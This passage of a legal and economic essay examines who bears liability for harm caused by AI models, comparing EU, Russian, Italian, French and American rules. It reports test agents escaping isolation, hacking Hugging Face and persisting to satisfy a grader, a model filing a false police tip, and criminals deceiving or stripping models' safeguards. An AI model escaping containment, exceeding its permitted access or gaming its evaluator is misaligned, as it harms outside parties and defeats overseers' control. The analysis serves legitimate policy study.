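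Under the European rule, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. A firm that bought a model's weights, fine-tuned them badly and sold the result could be liable, while the developer could argue that the version it supplied was not defective. This is close to Ramakrishnan's answer for the careless university, although the European rule does not require proof that the firm was careless.

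The presumptions of defect help a family that cannot examine the model. Under the directive, a court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The court may also presume causation because of technical complexity, on the same terms as it may presume a defect.

Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defect, not the volunteer who wrote the software. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that releases model weights for free because it expects their popularity to bring it business. The exemption was a reasonable way to protect volunteers, but if a court read "commercial" narrowly, large developers would gain another legal advantage from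 giving up control of a model.

The directive also excludes many of the losses that software causes. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive covers damage to natural persons, so a company cannot claim under it if an AI agent wrecks its systems. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, unless they use the property only for work or the data for professional purposes. If an agent sends someone's savings to a fraudster, that person has suffered none of these kinds of damage and would need another basis for a claim.

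A developer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This state-of-the-art defence could matter a lot for frontier models, since developers often cannot explain why the models fail. But a developer that hosts its model still controls it after release, so the developer must also consider what people learn after that point. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of product under certain conditions.

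*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 rules, suggests that the defence may be narrow. Patients had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but for a time had no way to identify the infected bags. The court refused to apply the defence because the risk was known. Developers likewise know that models sometimes invent facts, even if they cannot predict which answer will be false. If courts follow this reasoning, the defence would cover only kinds of failure that nobody had yet discovered.

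EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. If a state misses it, an injured person cannot sue a developer under the directive itself, because EU directives do not directly create duties for private companies. The person would have to seek compensation from the state or rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products already on the market by the deadline, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. Hosted models change often, so parties may also dispute whether a major update counts as a new product.

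### What national strict liability can still cover

Member states may not make their rules on defective products stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows this. The aim is to prevent differences between national laws from distorting competition and trade. But under the Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, victims would keep their rights under contract law and under rules that do not depend on a product defect. Special liability systems that existed on 30 July 1985 could also continue. The final directive keeps these exceptions.

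The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the earlier version of this ban in *González Sánchez* (2002). A patient who said a blood transfusion had infected her wanted to sue under an older Spanish consumer law that was more favourable. The court held that Spain could not keep a separate liability system with the same basis as the directive, but that claims based on fault or on a warranty against hidden defects could continue. Europeans can therefore still sue a developer for negligence.

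It is less clear whether claimants can use a national rule on dangerous activities. Someone relying on Estonia's clause, for example, would argue that the claim depends on danger, not on a defect. That argument is fairly strong if the developer was running the model for its own purposes, but weaker if the complaint is only that a model on the market was unsafe, because a court may treat that as a product liability claim. French courts already take that view of custody claims against producers. The same possible exceptions apply, for models nobody has marketed and for purely financial losses.

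Member states have more freedom to set liability rules for deployers. In a 2011 case from Besançon, where a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery, the Court of Justice allowed France to hold the hospital liable without fault because the hospital had used the mattress but not made it. A member state could also make a clinic strictly liable for the AI it uses, as long as the clinic could still seek to recover from the manufacturer. EU law thus leaves states freer to impose strict liability on a small clinic than on the developer that trained the model, although the developer has far more power to make the model safe. Only the EU could fully correct this, by changing its rules.

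### A shield for certified developers

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks that even holding developers liable for negligence goes too far when somebody else misuses their model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. People defrauded over the telephone cannot sue the phone company, and he argues that AI will support an even wider range of activity. He thinks few developers would stay in business if they had to pay for every misuse of their models.

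Ball therefore proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private certifiers to set safety standards and audit participating developers every year. A developer that passed would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, but would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The commission could also close down a lax certifier. All of that certifier's clients would then lose their protection, which would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

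The shield would not cover a developer's own use of its models. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people. He wrote this more than a year before an OpenAI model did escape from a test and hack other companies. The shield applies only to misuse, so it also should not protect a developer whose agent steals while following an innocent instruction.

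Ball has good reasons to distrust lawsuits as a way of setting safety standards. Most cases settle, juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money paid reaches victims. He cites an estimate that 85 per cent reaches them under the American vaccine compensation programme. But his proposal, unlike that programme, has no fund to pay injured people. If a certified developer was careless and a criminal used its model to write a destructive computer worm, the worm's victims could sue only the criminal unless they proved that the developer's conduct was worse than ordinary negligence.

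The comparison with utilities is also less convincing for hosted models. A power company cannot tell whether a customer is using electricity to run a hospital or to forge banknotes, but the developer of a hosted model can often tell what a customer is doing and refuse to help. The comparison suits open weights better, and Ball thinks negligence treats their developers especially harshly. A jury could always find that a hosted release would have been safer, so in practice a developer that published weights might be liable however careful it was. Ramakrishnan's version of negligence would allow that developer to defend the release by citing its benefits, but a jury might give those benefits little weight after a disaster.

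Ball would consider limiting the shield to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the law could presume that a certified developer had been careful and let victims try to prove otherwise, or it could remove the shield. The ARCH Act imposes strict liability only for much larger losses, so a legislature could adopt it alongside Ball's shield. Developers would then face their heaviest liability for catastrophes, and victims of ordinary misuse could usually sue only the person who misused the model.

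## Who answers when harm passes through other people's use

Ball's shield would protect a developer only when somebody else had misused its model. The rules on dangerous things implicitly draw a similar line, because they place liability on whoever holds, controls or runs something, and who that is changes as a model passes to other people. Four situations show where the line falls if the law of Russia, Italy, France or an American state governs the whole event. No court appears to have decided any of them, so the results are inferences from older cases about cars, boilers and blasting.

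### The developer runs the model itself

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and was taking a difficult test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they used an internal software store to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

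On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet. Over the next few days the agents used previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they took some private data. Most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for, but they carried on because they had read that the grader also checked how they found it, although OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

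Hugging Face would have good evidence that OpenAI was careless. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access. In early July the agents crashed the software store, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board. The agents were back online by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concludes in its own technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Strict liability therefore matters less here than it would if OpenAI had been careful.

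Under Russia's Article 1079, OpenAI would be the holder and could not use the theft defence, since nobody took the model from it. A court would still have to accept that a model is a source of increased danger, but it would have strong evidence that people could not fully control this one. Russian law allows a smaller award when the victim was grossly negligent, and OpenAI might ask for one because of the exposed credentials. That argument is weak, because the credentials belonged to users and Hugging Face could not have repaired flaws that nobody knew about.

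In Italy, the difficult step would again be classifying the activity as dangerous, though a court could classify hacking tests that way because of the means used. OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken all suitable measures, which the events of May and July make almost impossible. Under French law, the result would depend on whether software counts as a thing, since OpenAI had the use, direction and control of a model it had never marketed.

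The defendant is just as easy to identify under American law. OpenAI was carrying on an unusual activity itself, so the cases that protect sellers would not help it. The claim would probably still fail, because section 20 of the Third Restatement requires physical harm, but Hugging Face's loss was having to investigate the breach, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes.

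Ramakrishnan imagines almost the same situation. A model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, and the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. The intrusion might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, if courts treated the model as capable of breaking the law, but the company has no remedy in tort law. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges who want to help the company could borrow from that statute to create a new duty of care. Hugging Face might instead argue that a server it had to rebuild is damaged property. A court could accept that, but the damage is very different from the cracked wall in Brooklyn.

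Anthropic's incident of 18 July 2026 was much smaller. The company had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the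 known cases as minimal.

That tip hurt nobody, so nobody could win damages for it under any of the four laws. Suppose instead that the form had named a neighbour and the police had locked him up for two days. Anthropic would be holder, custodian and actor, because it ran the model. The decision to arrest him would probably not break the causal link between the tip and his detention, since police sites collect tips so that officers can act on them.

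The kind of harm the neighbour suffered would make his claim difficult. Ramakrishnan notes that most common-law authority protects liberty only against deliberate imprisonment. Section 20 would not help someone who suffered no physical harm. In Russia he could claim for damage to his reputation without proving fault, but courts there normally protect people who report suspected crimes in good faith. A judge would have to decide whether a tip invented by a machine deserves the same protection. In France, Anthropic could object that Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and that victims cannot sue producers as custodians. The neighbour could reply, with good reason, that Anthropic was using the model and had sold him nothing.

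A developer may share control of a model even during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. If both companies helped cause a loss, Article 1080 in Russia and Article 2055 in Italy would let the victim recover the full loss from either company, provided both were liable. French courts would look first for one custodian, presumably the company running the model. Under American negligence law, Ramakrishnan would hold testing firms liable at least when they were egregiously careless, but thinks non-profit testers might deserve immunity. Immunity for non-profits seems sensible, because a small charity facing the same liability as the developer might stop testing.

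### A wrong dose

A software firm sells clinics a dosing assistant built on a hosted model. The assistant recommends ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, a nurse gives the drug, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. The clinic, the software firm and the model's developer are the three businesses between the patient and the model's weights.

In Russia the patient could probably recover from the clinic without Article 1079, because Article 1095 also covers defective services and she is a consumer of medical treatment, even though the clinic bought the software for business. To recover from the developer under Article 1079, she would need to show that the model itself was the dangerous source. A court might well find instead that the source was the activity of dosing patients, which the clinic or the software firm carried on, because the same model also writes appointment letters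 and the nurse had a chance to notice the error. The patient could still sue the developer under Article 1064, and the developer would then have to disprove fault.

An Italian clinic is liable to its patients under contract law, so the patient would need Article 2050 only against the other two firms. She could compare the assistant to the contaminated drug whose maker Italian courts held liable under that article. The comparison is imperfect, because the drug was dangerous to any patient who took it, while the assistant's mistake depended on one patient's details, which the developer may never have seen. If both firms were liable, each would owe her the full amount.

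The French custody rule would hardly apply here. Since 2002, French doctors and clinics have been liable for harm from treatment only if they were at fault, except when a defective health product caused the harm. The software firm and the developer are producers, so the patient would have to sue them under the product liability rules instead of the custody rule, and prove a defect. If she did, each company could be liable for the full amount.

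American courts would almost certainly refuse to call the assistant abnormally dangerous, because a competent check of the dose removes most of the danger. The patient would have to rely on negligence or product liability. In a negligence claim, she would also have to show that the developer's specific failure caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, she would have to show that the test would have prevented this overdose. Weil argues that this will be so hard to prove, because models are opaque, that strict liability is necessary.

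Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement once a plaintiff has proved carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a doctor had prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug, and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident then happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. This inference would help the patient if the skipped test was meant to catch dosing errors, but it would help less if the test was a general one of the model's honesty.

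Comparing the assistant with competent clinicians works only while clinicians reach their own answers. Ramakrishnan points out that once nearly all of them use the same model, its error rate will match theirs by definition. He raises this as an objection to treating a model as negligent in its own right, but it would cause the same problem in a dispute over whether the assistant was defective.

### A criminal uses a hosted model

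A gang pays for access to a hosted model and falsely tells it that a hospital has asked them to test its defences. The model breaks into the hospital's computers and encrypts them. Ambulances go elsewhere, a patient dies during the longer journey, and the hospital loses a week's income.

Developers can foresee this kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers six months in which the company identified and disrupted operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals who were using Claude. The report also shows that a host can sometimes stop such an attack. Both the foreseeability of the misuse and the host's ability to stop it matter to whether the gang's crime breaks the causal link between the developer and the death.

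In American negligence law, a user's crime often does not excuse the developer. Ramakrishnan cites section 449 of the Second Restatement, under which a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that crime likely. A victim's family would therefore focus on the developer's monitoring. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user obtains instructions for a chemical weapon from a model by claiming to want them for defence. A careful person told the same story might have responded as the model did, but the developer may still have been careless if it had no system to detect suspicious patterns in the user's requests.

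The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities is less favourable to victims when a crime causes the harm. Section 522 of the Second Restatement keeps a blaster liable when someone else's innocent, careless or reckless act causes the harm, but it does not mention deliberate wrongdoing. Section 20 of the Third Restatement, read literally, excludes deliberate misuse.

Under Russia's Article 1079, the gang's crime is not in itself a defence, because the gang never took the model from its holder. The parties would instead dispute what caused the death. A taxi firm, as the holder of a dangerous vehicle, is liable if its driver speeds at a passenger's request and hits someone. It is not liable if the passenger robs a bank, because robbery is not what makes cars dangerous. If the model had only explained how such attacks work, the developer's position would resemble the taxi firm's in the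 robbery case. Here the model carried out the attack from the developer's own computers, which is closer to the speeding case, so the developer would probably be liable if the court accepted that the model was a source of increased danger.

An Italian court would ask whether the gang's act was enough on its own to cause the harm. It probably was not, since the gang needed the model to break in. The developer would then have to prove that it had taken all suitable measures against misuse. A developer that had stopped many similar attacks would have a reasonable argument, but Italian courts seldom accept this defence. The family could also reply that one more check on customers' identities would have been a suitable measure.

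In France, the gang's crime would probably not count as force majeure, because attempts at misuse are so common. But the developer would hardly need that defence. It sells access to the model, so the family would have to bring a product liability claim and prove that the safeguards fell short of what people are entitled to expect. If the family won, the gang's part in the attack would not reduce the damages the developer owed.

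The gang is liable under every system, but it probably lives abroad or has hidden its money. Under joint liability, each liable party owes the whole sum, so a developer responsible only for weak monitoring would pay for everything.

### The same attack with downloaded weights

Suppose the gang instead downloads a model's weights, trains away its refusals and carries out the same attack from rented servers. The patient dies in the same way, but the gang is the holder, custodian and operator of the copy it used. The developer did nothing after publishing the weights and could not have seen the attack coming.

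Article 1079 would not apply to the developer unless a Russian court treated publication as a dangerous activity. The family could bring an ordinary claim under Article 1064, but would first have to show that publication caused the death. Under French law, the gang had custody of the copy's behaviour and had altered its structure. The family could still allege a product defect, and the developer would answer that the model was safe enough when released.

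Italian decisions on manufacturers, such as the one on the contaminated drug, leave a narrow possibility that the developer would be liable. To avoid liability, it would have to show that it had taken all suitable measures to keep its safeguards in place. Ramakrishnan reports that researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive tampering in open models but have not yet succeeded, so the only measure certain to work would have been to keep the weights private. Requiring that would in effect make developers liable for any harm done with the capable models they published. A court would more likely find that the gang's changes had broken the causal link.

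Strict liability would probably fail here under the American cases on sellers of dangerous things. The developer could still be liable for negligence if it had no good reason to publish such a model. Product liability may depend on the developer's motives. Ramakrishnan thinks that publishing weights to gain a business advantage is arguably commercial distribution, but that publishing them without such a motive almost certainly is not. Courts could extend product liability to cover both, but they would then risk holding a hobbyist liable for putting the downloaded model into a small free app, because product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution.

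Whatever the liability rule, the family has to know which model the gang used. The host of a model can keep records of each customer's requests, but a downloaded copy sends nothing back to its developer. In practice, many victims of a stripped model would lose because they could not identify it.

### Which losses count

All four systems compensate death and bodily injury, so the family always has a recognised loss. The hospital's position varies more. Under Article 15 of the Russian Civil Code, recoverable losses include both the cost of restoring what the victim lost and the profit it would have made. Italian law compensates "unjust" damage, which can include some purely financial losses. French tort law covers financial loss in principle, but it is unsettled whether the hospital could use the custody rule for business losses that product liability leaves out.

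An American court would probably reject the hospital's claim for lost income, and perhaps its claim for the cost of restoring the files, because the machines still work. If the attack had burnt out a scanner, the hospital would have property damage and a much better claim. Courts use this distinction to stop one accident from producing an unlimited number of claims, though it makes little economic sense for a hospital that cannot admit patients.

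Classifying a model as dangerous does little to help people whose reputations it damages. Since 2000, French courts have required claims over defamatory statements to be brought under the press law of 1881. Russian victims need not show that the source was dangerous. American victims normally rely on defamation law, though Ramakrishnan notes that some courts have considered a general duty to take care not to injure reputations. An Italian victim could try Article 2050, but separate limits on compensation for non-financial harm would also apply.

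### Where the danger rules fit

The table concerns the four danger and custody rules, with other claims mentioned where they would decide who pays.

| Case | Russia, Article 1079 | Italy, Article 2050 | France, Article 1242 | US, abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test breaches another company | Inference: developer liable if a model is a source of increased danger | Inference: developer liable if the testing is dangerous | Inference: developer liable if software is a thing | Inference: not liable, because the loss is not physical |
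| Wrong dose from a product built on a hosted model | Inference: developer liable only if the model itself, not the dosing, is the source | Inference: software firm and developer liable only if automated dosing is dangerous | Inference: rule displaced; patient must prove fault or a defect | Inference: not liable, because careful checking removes most of the danger |
| Criminal attacks a hospital with a hosted model | Inference: developer liable if the model carried out the attack | Inference: developer liable unless it took all suitable measures, if running the model is dangerous | Inference: rule displaced; family must prove a defect | Inference: not liable, because the risk comes from misuse; negligence possible |
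| Same attack with stripped weights | Inference: only the gang liable | Inference: developer probably not liable, because the gang's changes break the causal link | Inference: only the gang liable as custodian | Inference: developer not liable, because it only supplied the model; negligence possible |

The danger rules fit best when the developer runs the model and worst when strangers run altered copies. The American column is consistent with this even though the developer escapes strict liability in every row, because the reasons differ. In the first row, the developer escapes because of the kind of loss. If OpenAI's agents had disabled a hospital's ventilators and killed someone, the family would have a serious argument under section 20. In the last row, the developer would not be strictly liable even for a death, because somebody else carried on the dangerous activity.

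Control explains only part of the table. The developer of a hosted model has as much technical control in the wrong-dose case as it has over the gang's copy in the third case, but the danger rules fit the wrong-dose case poorly, largely because medical and product liability law already cover the accident. The rules' good fit in the first row may also be less useful than it looks, since Hugging Face could probably prove negligence without them. It could do so partly because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own failures, so a victim of a more secretive developer would benefit more from a rule that made such an account unnecessary.

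### Does hosting keep the developer in control?

A supporter of strict liability could object that the developer of a hosted model keeps control of it even when customers use it, because the developer runs every request on its own computers, can refuse any request, and can change the model overnight. If so, the second and third cases belong with the first, and a developer should be as responsible for the gang's attack as for its own failed test.

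The argument applies well to the gang's case. An attack takes many steps, each of which passes through the developer's systems, and Anthropic has disrupted such operations, which shows that monitoring for them is practical. The developer may miss some, but a custodian or holder does not escape liability merely because its control failed. For example, OpenAI was still the model's holder after its agents got around the repairs of early July.

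It works less well for the overdose, because a developer could read the whole exchange and still not know that the clinic had typed the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The developer can change the model, but the clinic knows what a particular answer will be used for. A court could treat hosting as control over dangers visible in the requests, and leave the clinic and the software firm responsible for errors that only they could recognise. This would be harder to apply than always holding the host liable, but it would match liability more closely to what each firm could prevent.

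If courts accepted the argument about hosting but found no way to hold developers that publish weights liable, they would add to the legal advantage that publishing already has under the Russian and American rules. Ramakrishnan identifies a further incentive to publish, which is that attacks are hard to trace to a downloaded model. Under negligence, a developer that chose the riskier kind of release for this reason would also be more likely to be found to have taken too little care. Strict liability lacks this deterrent because it applies whether or not the choice was reasonable.

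The effect on releases is probably modest for a company's best models, since publishing the weights would let competitors offer the same service without paying for training. It could be stronger for an older model that no longer earns much but still attracts lawsuits, and for companies that already profit when other people build on their models. A rule that kept developers liable after they published weights, as the ARCH Act would for five years, would discourage these developers from publishing.

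That would have drawbacks too, as Hugging Face discovered while investigating the breach. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the guardrails on hosted models could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. It used the model to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events without sending the stolen credentials in its logs to anyone else.

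## How each rule changes what a developer spends on safety

Liability affects safety through what a developer expects to pay if it takes more care or less. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model that economists usually start from. A company spends x on care. More care lowers p(x), the chance of an accident, though each further dollar lowers it by less. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of care is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

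x + p(x)h

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent, and an accident would cost strangers $400 million. The developer has three options, with invented figures in millions of dollars:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| Basic | 10 | 4% | 16 | 26 |
| High | 30 | 3% | 12 | 42 |

Basic care is best because it costs 10 and avoids 24 of expected harm, whereas high care costs another 20 and avoids only 4 more.

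Under strict liability, the developer bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it chooses basic care, which has the lowest total. Under negligence, if the court treats basic care as reasonable, a developer that takes it spends 10 and owes nothing. A developer that takes no care expects to pay 40 in damages, and one that takes high care spends an extra 20 for no legal benefit, so the developer again chooses basic care. The developer bears the remaining 16 of expected harm under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence.

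Under strict liability, a court has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to know what each precaution costs, how much it reduces the risk, and which precautions the developer took.

### Whether to release at all

Suppose the release would earn the developer 20 before it pays for care or damages. Under negligence, it would keep 10 (20 − 10), so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would lose 6 (20 − 26), so it cancels. On these figures, cancelling is the right choice because the release would cost society more than it brings in.

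The decision to release a model concerns the activity level (how much of something people do) rather than the care level (how carefully they do it). For a hosted model, the activity level includes the number of agents running. Doubling that number might double the expected harm, but under a negligence rule a careful developer would pay only for the additional care.

*In support of "no-fault" civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) argues that making producers pay for errors nobody could have prevented discourages the technology without making it safer. Marchisio would instead compensate victims of such errors through a no-fault scheme. The argument is right about care, since paying the last 16 doesn't lead the developer to take more care. But that payment also stops a release worth only 20.

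If the release also brings 15 of benefits to people who don't pay the developer, it becomes worthwhile, because 35 − 26 = 9. But a strictly liable developer still loses 6 and cancels it. A subsidy of more than 6 would make the release profitable, if officials could work out the right amount. Under negligence the release goes ahead, but it would have gone ahead without the outside benefit too.

A court could do better by treating the decision to release as part of reasonable care. It would then find the release careless if the total benefit was 20 and reasonable if it was 35. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law already permits this. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

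Weil doubts that courts would often go so far with AI. Ramakrishnan accepts that no judge would hold a truck driver careless for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store. He attributes this to social norms, which tolerate ordinary driving but not the release of an AI system that might do serious, unpredictable harm. This argument is persuasive for an agent that steals, but less so for a decision to run twice as many agents, which is more like taking the longer route. A court would also still need an estimate of the outside benefits.

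How much liability matters also depends on whether the people hurt are customers or strangers. Shavell shows that if customers can see how risky each company's product is, they pay less for a dangerous one, so companies take care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk in the industry, no company can charge more for being safer, so without liability none has a reason to spend on safety. If customers underestimate the risk, they buy too much under negligence, whereas strict liability builds the expected harm into the price. Strangers, such as the patients of a hospital that a criminal attacks with a model, aren't buying anything, so they can't influence the developer by paying less for a risky product.

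Russia's Article 1079, the French custody rule and the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities give the strict result, but only for developers they cover. A developer that publishes its weights may fall outside all three, and then only fault or product liability gives it a reason to spend the 10. Product liability falls between strict liability and fault, and Ramakrishnan considers several central forms of American product liability close to negligence in content. A developer facing it has good reason to make a model as safe as courts expect, but less reason to go further.

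### When courts cannot tell what care was due

The example so far assumes that victims can always prove carelessness. If they could prove it only one time in five, a developer that took no care would expect to pay 8 instead of 40, which is less than the cost of basic care. In this example, the developer skips basic care whenever victims can prove carelessness less than one time in four.

Reversing the burden of proof corrects this. A developer that took no care would have no evidence of care to show the court and would expect to pay the full 40, so it takes basic care instead. Russia's ordinary fault rule works this way, and so would the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

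Italy's Article 2050 reverses the burden of proof but also raises the standard to "all suitable measures". If Italian courts took that to mean high care, the developer would face a cost of 30 for high care or 26 for basic care, including damages. It would choose basic care and pay for accidents, as under strict liability. But if high care cost 25, the developer would buy it to escape liability. Society would then bear 37 (25 for care and 12 in harm) instead of 26. The Italian rule could therefore match strict liability or lead to far too much care, depending on how courts interpret "suitable" and what the precautions cost.

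An uncertain standard can have a similar effect. Suppose a court would find basic care inadequate half the time, so the developer expects to pay 10 for care and 8 in damages, or 18 in total. For another 5, it could commission an audit that always satisfies the court but only reduces the chance of an accident from 4% to 3.5%. The developer buys the audit because its total cost falls to 15, even though the audit prevents only 2 in expected harm. Shavell shows that mistakes in assessing care tend to make companies take too much of it, provided the mistakes are not too large. Companies take too little care if they can predict that courts will accept it.

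Courts might make that second mistake by accepting whatever leading AI companies usually do as reasonable, but American law gives them a way to avoid it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio was not reasonably equipped, although most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. They argue that voluntary AI standards could carry legal weight for the same reason. But the costs and benefits of most precautions against a frontier model's failures are less clear than those of a radio.

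Strict liability avoids these problems because the developer, not the court, compares the precautions. It also covers precautions that no court would notice. Shavell observes that a building firm might know its old crane needs replacing but keep using it because an accident victim would struggle to prove this. For an AI company, the equivalent might be how long its engineers spend investigating an odd result during training. A strictly liable developer has a reason to give them enough time even if no outsider would ever learn that they had stopped early.

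The weakness of leaving the comparison to the developer is that the developer acts on its own view of the risk. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, models an injurer and a victim who disagree about how likely harm is, and finds that care follows the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and the victim's under negligence. Suppose the developer in the example optimistically puts the chance of an accident at 3% without care and 1.2% with basic care. Under strict liability it expects to pay 12 without care and 14.8 with it, so it takes none. Under negligence it takes basic care, because that costs 10 and avoids the expected liability of 12.

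A developer confident that its model is safe may take no precautions, even though it must pay for any harm that occurs. This qualifies Weil's claim that liability works even when experts disagree about AI risk. For overconfident injurers, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages greater than the harm. When the injurer is the more worried party, Franzoni prefers negligence.

### When developer and deployer can both prevent the accident

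Suppose the firm that deploys the agent could spend 3 on checking the agent's work, which would cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 2% and expected losses by 8. If the developer alone has to compensate victims, as under channelled liability, the deployer gains nothing by checking unless its contract requires it. If the deployer alone pays, as under Vietnam's law on high-risk systems, it checks, but the developer has less reason to fix the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to liability tends to invest too little in preventing it. In its example, the person who approves an AI system's last step can be liable for an error, but the designer of the memory component that caused it is not.

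The French split between custody of structure and custody of behaviour makes the developer and the deployer each liable for their own kind of mistake. That works when each can prevent only its own mistakes. But suppose a warning that costs the developer 1 would prevent deployer errors that cause 6 in expected harm. If those errors count as behaviour, the deployer bears the 6 and the developer has no legal reason to add the warning. Deployers might pay extra for the warning if they knew how much it would save them, but a small business may never have thought about the error.

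Joint liability handles this better if the firms later divide the damages among themselves according to fault, as the Russian Civil Code provides. A deployer that skipped the check would have to reimburse a careful developer, so it has a reason to spend the 3. The court still has to decide who was careless, but the victim can collect damages before it does.

A developer that is jointly liable with a careless deployer cannot recover the deployer's share if the deployer has no money. Suppose careless deployers raise the chance of an accident by five percentage points, which adds 20 to expected harm, and few of them could pay. Under strict joint liability, the developer would bear that 20 as well. It would monitor deployers if doing so cost 8 and cut the added risk to one point, saving 16. If monitoring cost more than it saved, the developer might refuse small customers or cancel the release,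 even though it had done nothing wrong itself. Under negligence, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for its deployers' mistakes.

The developer may also pass the cost of liability on to deployers, the firms that build on its technology. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this relationship mathematically. In the model, making the developer liable directly raises safety spending, but it also lowers everyone's profits and so leaves them less to invest. Under some assumptions, the developer only raises its access fees, and safety investment does not change. Joint liability might then amount to compulsory insurance for victims, paid for by deployers.

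Users can prevent accidents too, and many of them are also the victims. If a company expects full compensation when an agent empties its bank account, it has little reason to be careful about giving the agent the password. Shavell shows that both sides take the right amount of care if courts correctly identify careless victims and refuse them damages. But no rule of this type can also lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. Under strict liability, careful users delegate too much to agents because someone else pays for accidents, and under negligence, developers release too much.

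### What the money buys

The model adds up all spending on care, but some kinds of spending make people much safer than others. Liability supports safety research least. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, calls this research a public good, because one company's discovery also helps its rivals and is hard to keep secret. Suppose a new training method would cost 20 to develop and would prevent 12 of harm from the inventor's models and 30 from its competitors'. A strictly liable developer would save only 12 in damages, so it wouldn't develop the method. Under negligence the incentive is probably even weaker, since courts are more likely to look at whether a company used known methods than at whether it should have invented better ones. Weil suggests supporting safety research with prizes and other public funding.

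Refusals do the developer little harm but can do a lot of harm to everybody else, and strict liability encourages too many of them. The same pressure can affect which customers a company seeks. Ramakrishnan thinks a chatbot for the general public, some of whom have mental-health problems, probably brings much more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses. A developer might therefore favour the business market under either rule, but more strongly under strict liability.

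Monitoring users costs more than refusing requests, but it can stop a criminal without refusing everyone else. This makes it attractive to a host that is strictly liable for misuse of its model. Under negligence, the host has a reason to monitor as far as a court would expect. Rules that depend on what the company actually knew can discourage monitoring altogether. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, point out that such rules reward people for not finding out, while negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have known. The Illinois bill's recklessness standard comes close to such a rule, since recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk.

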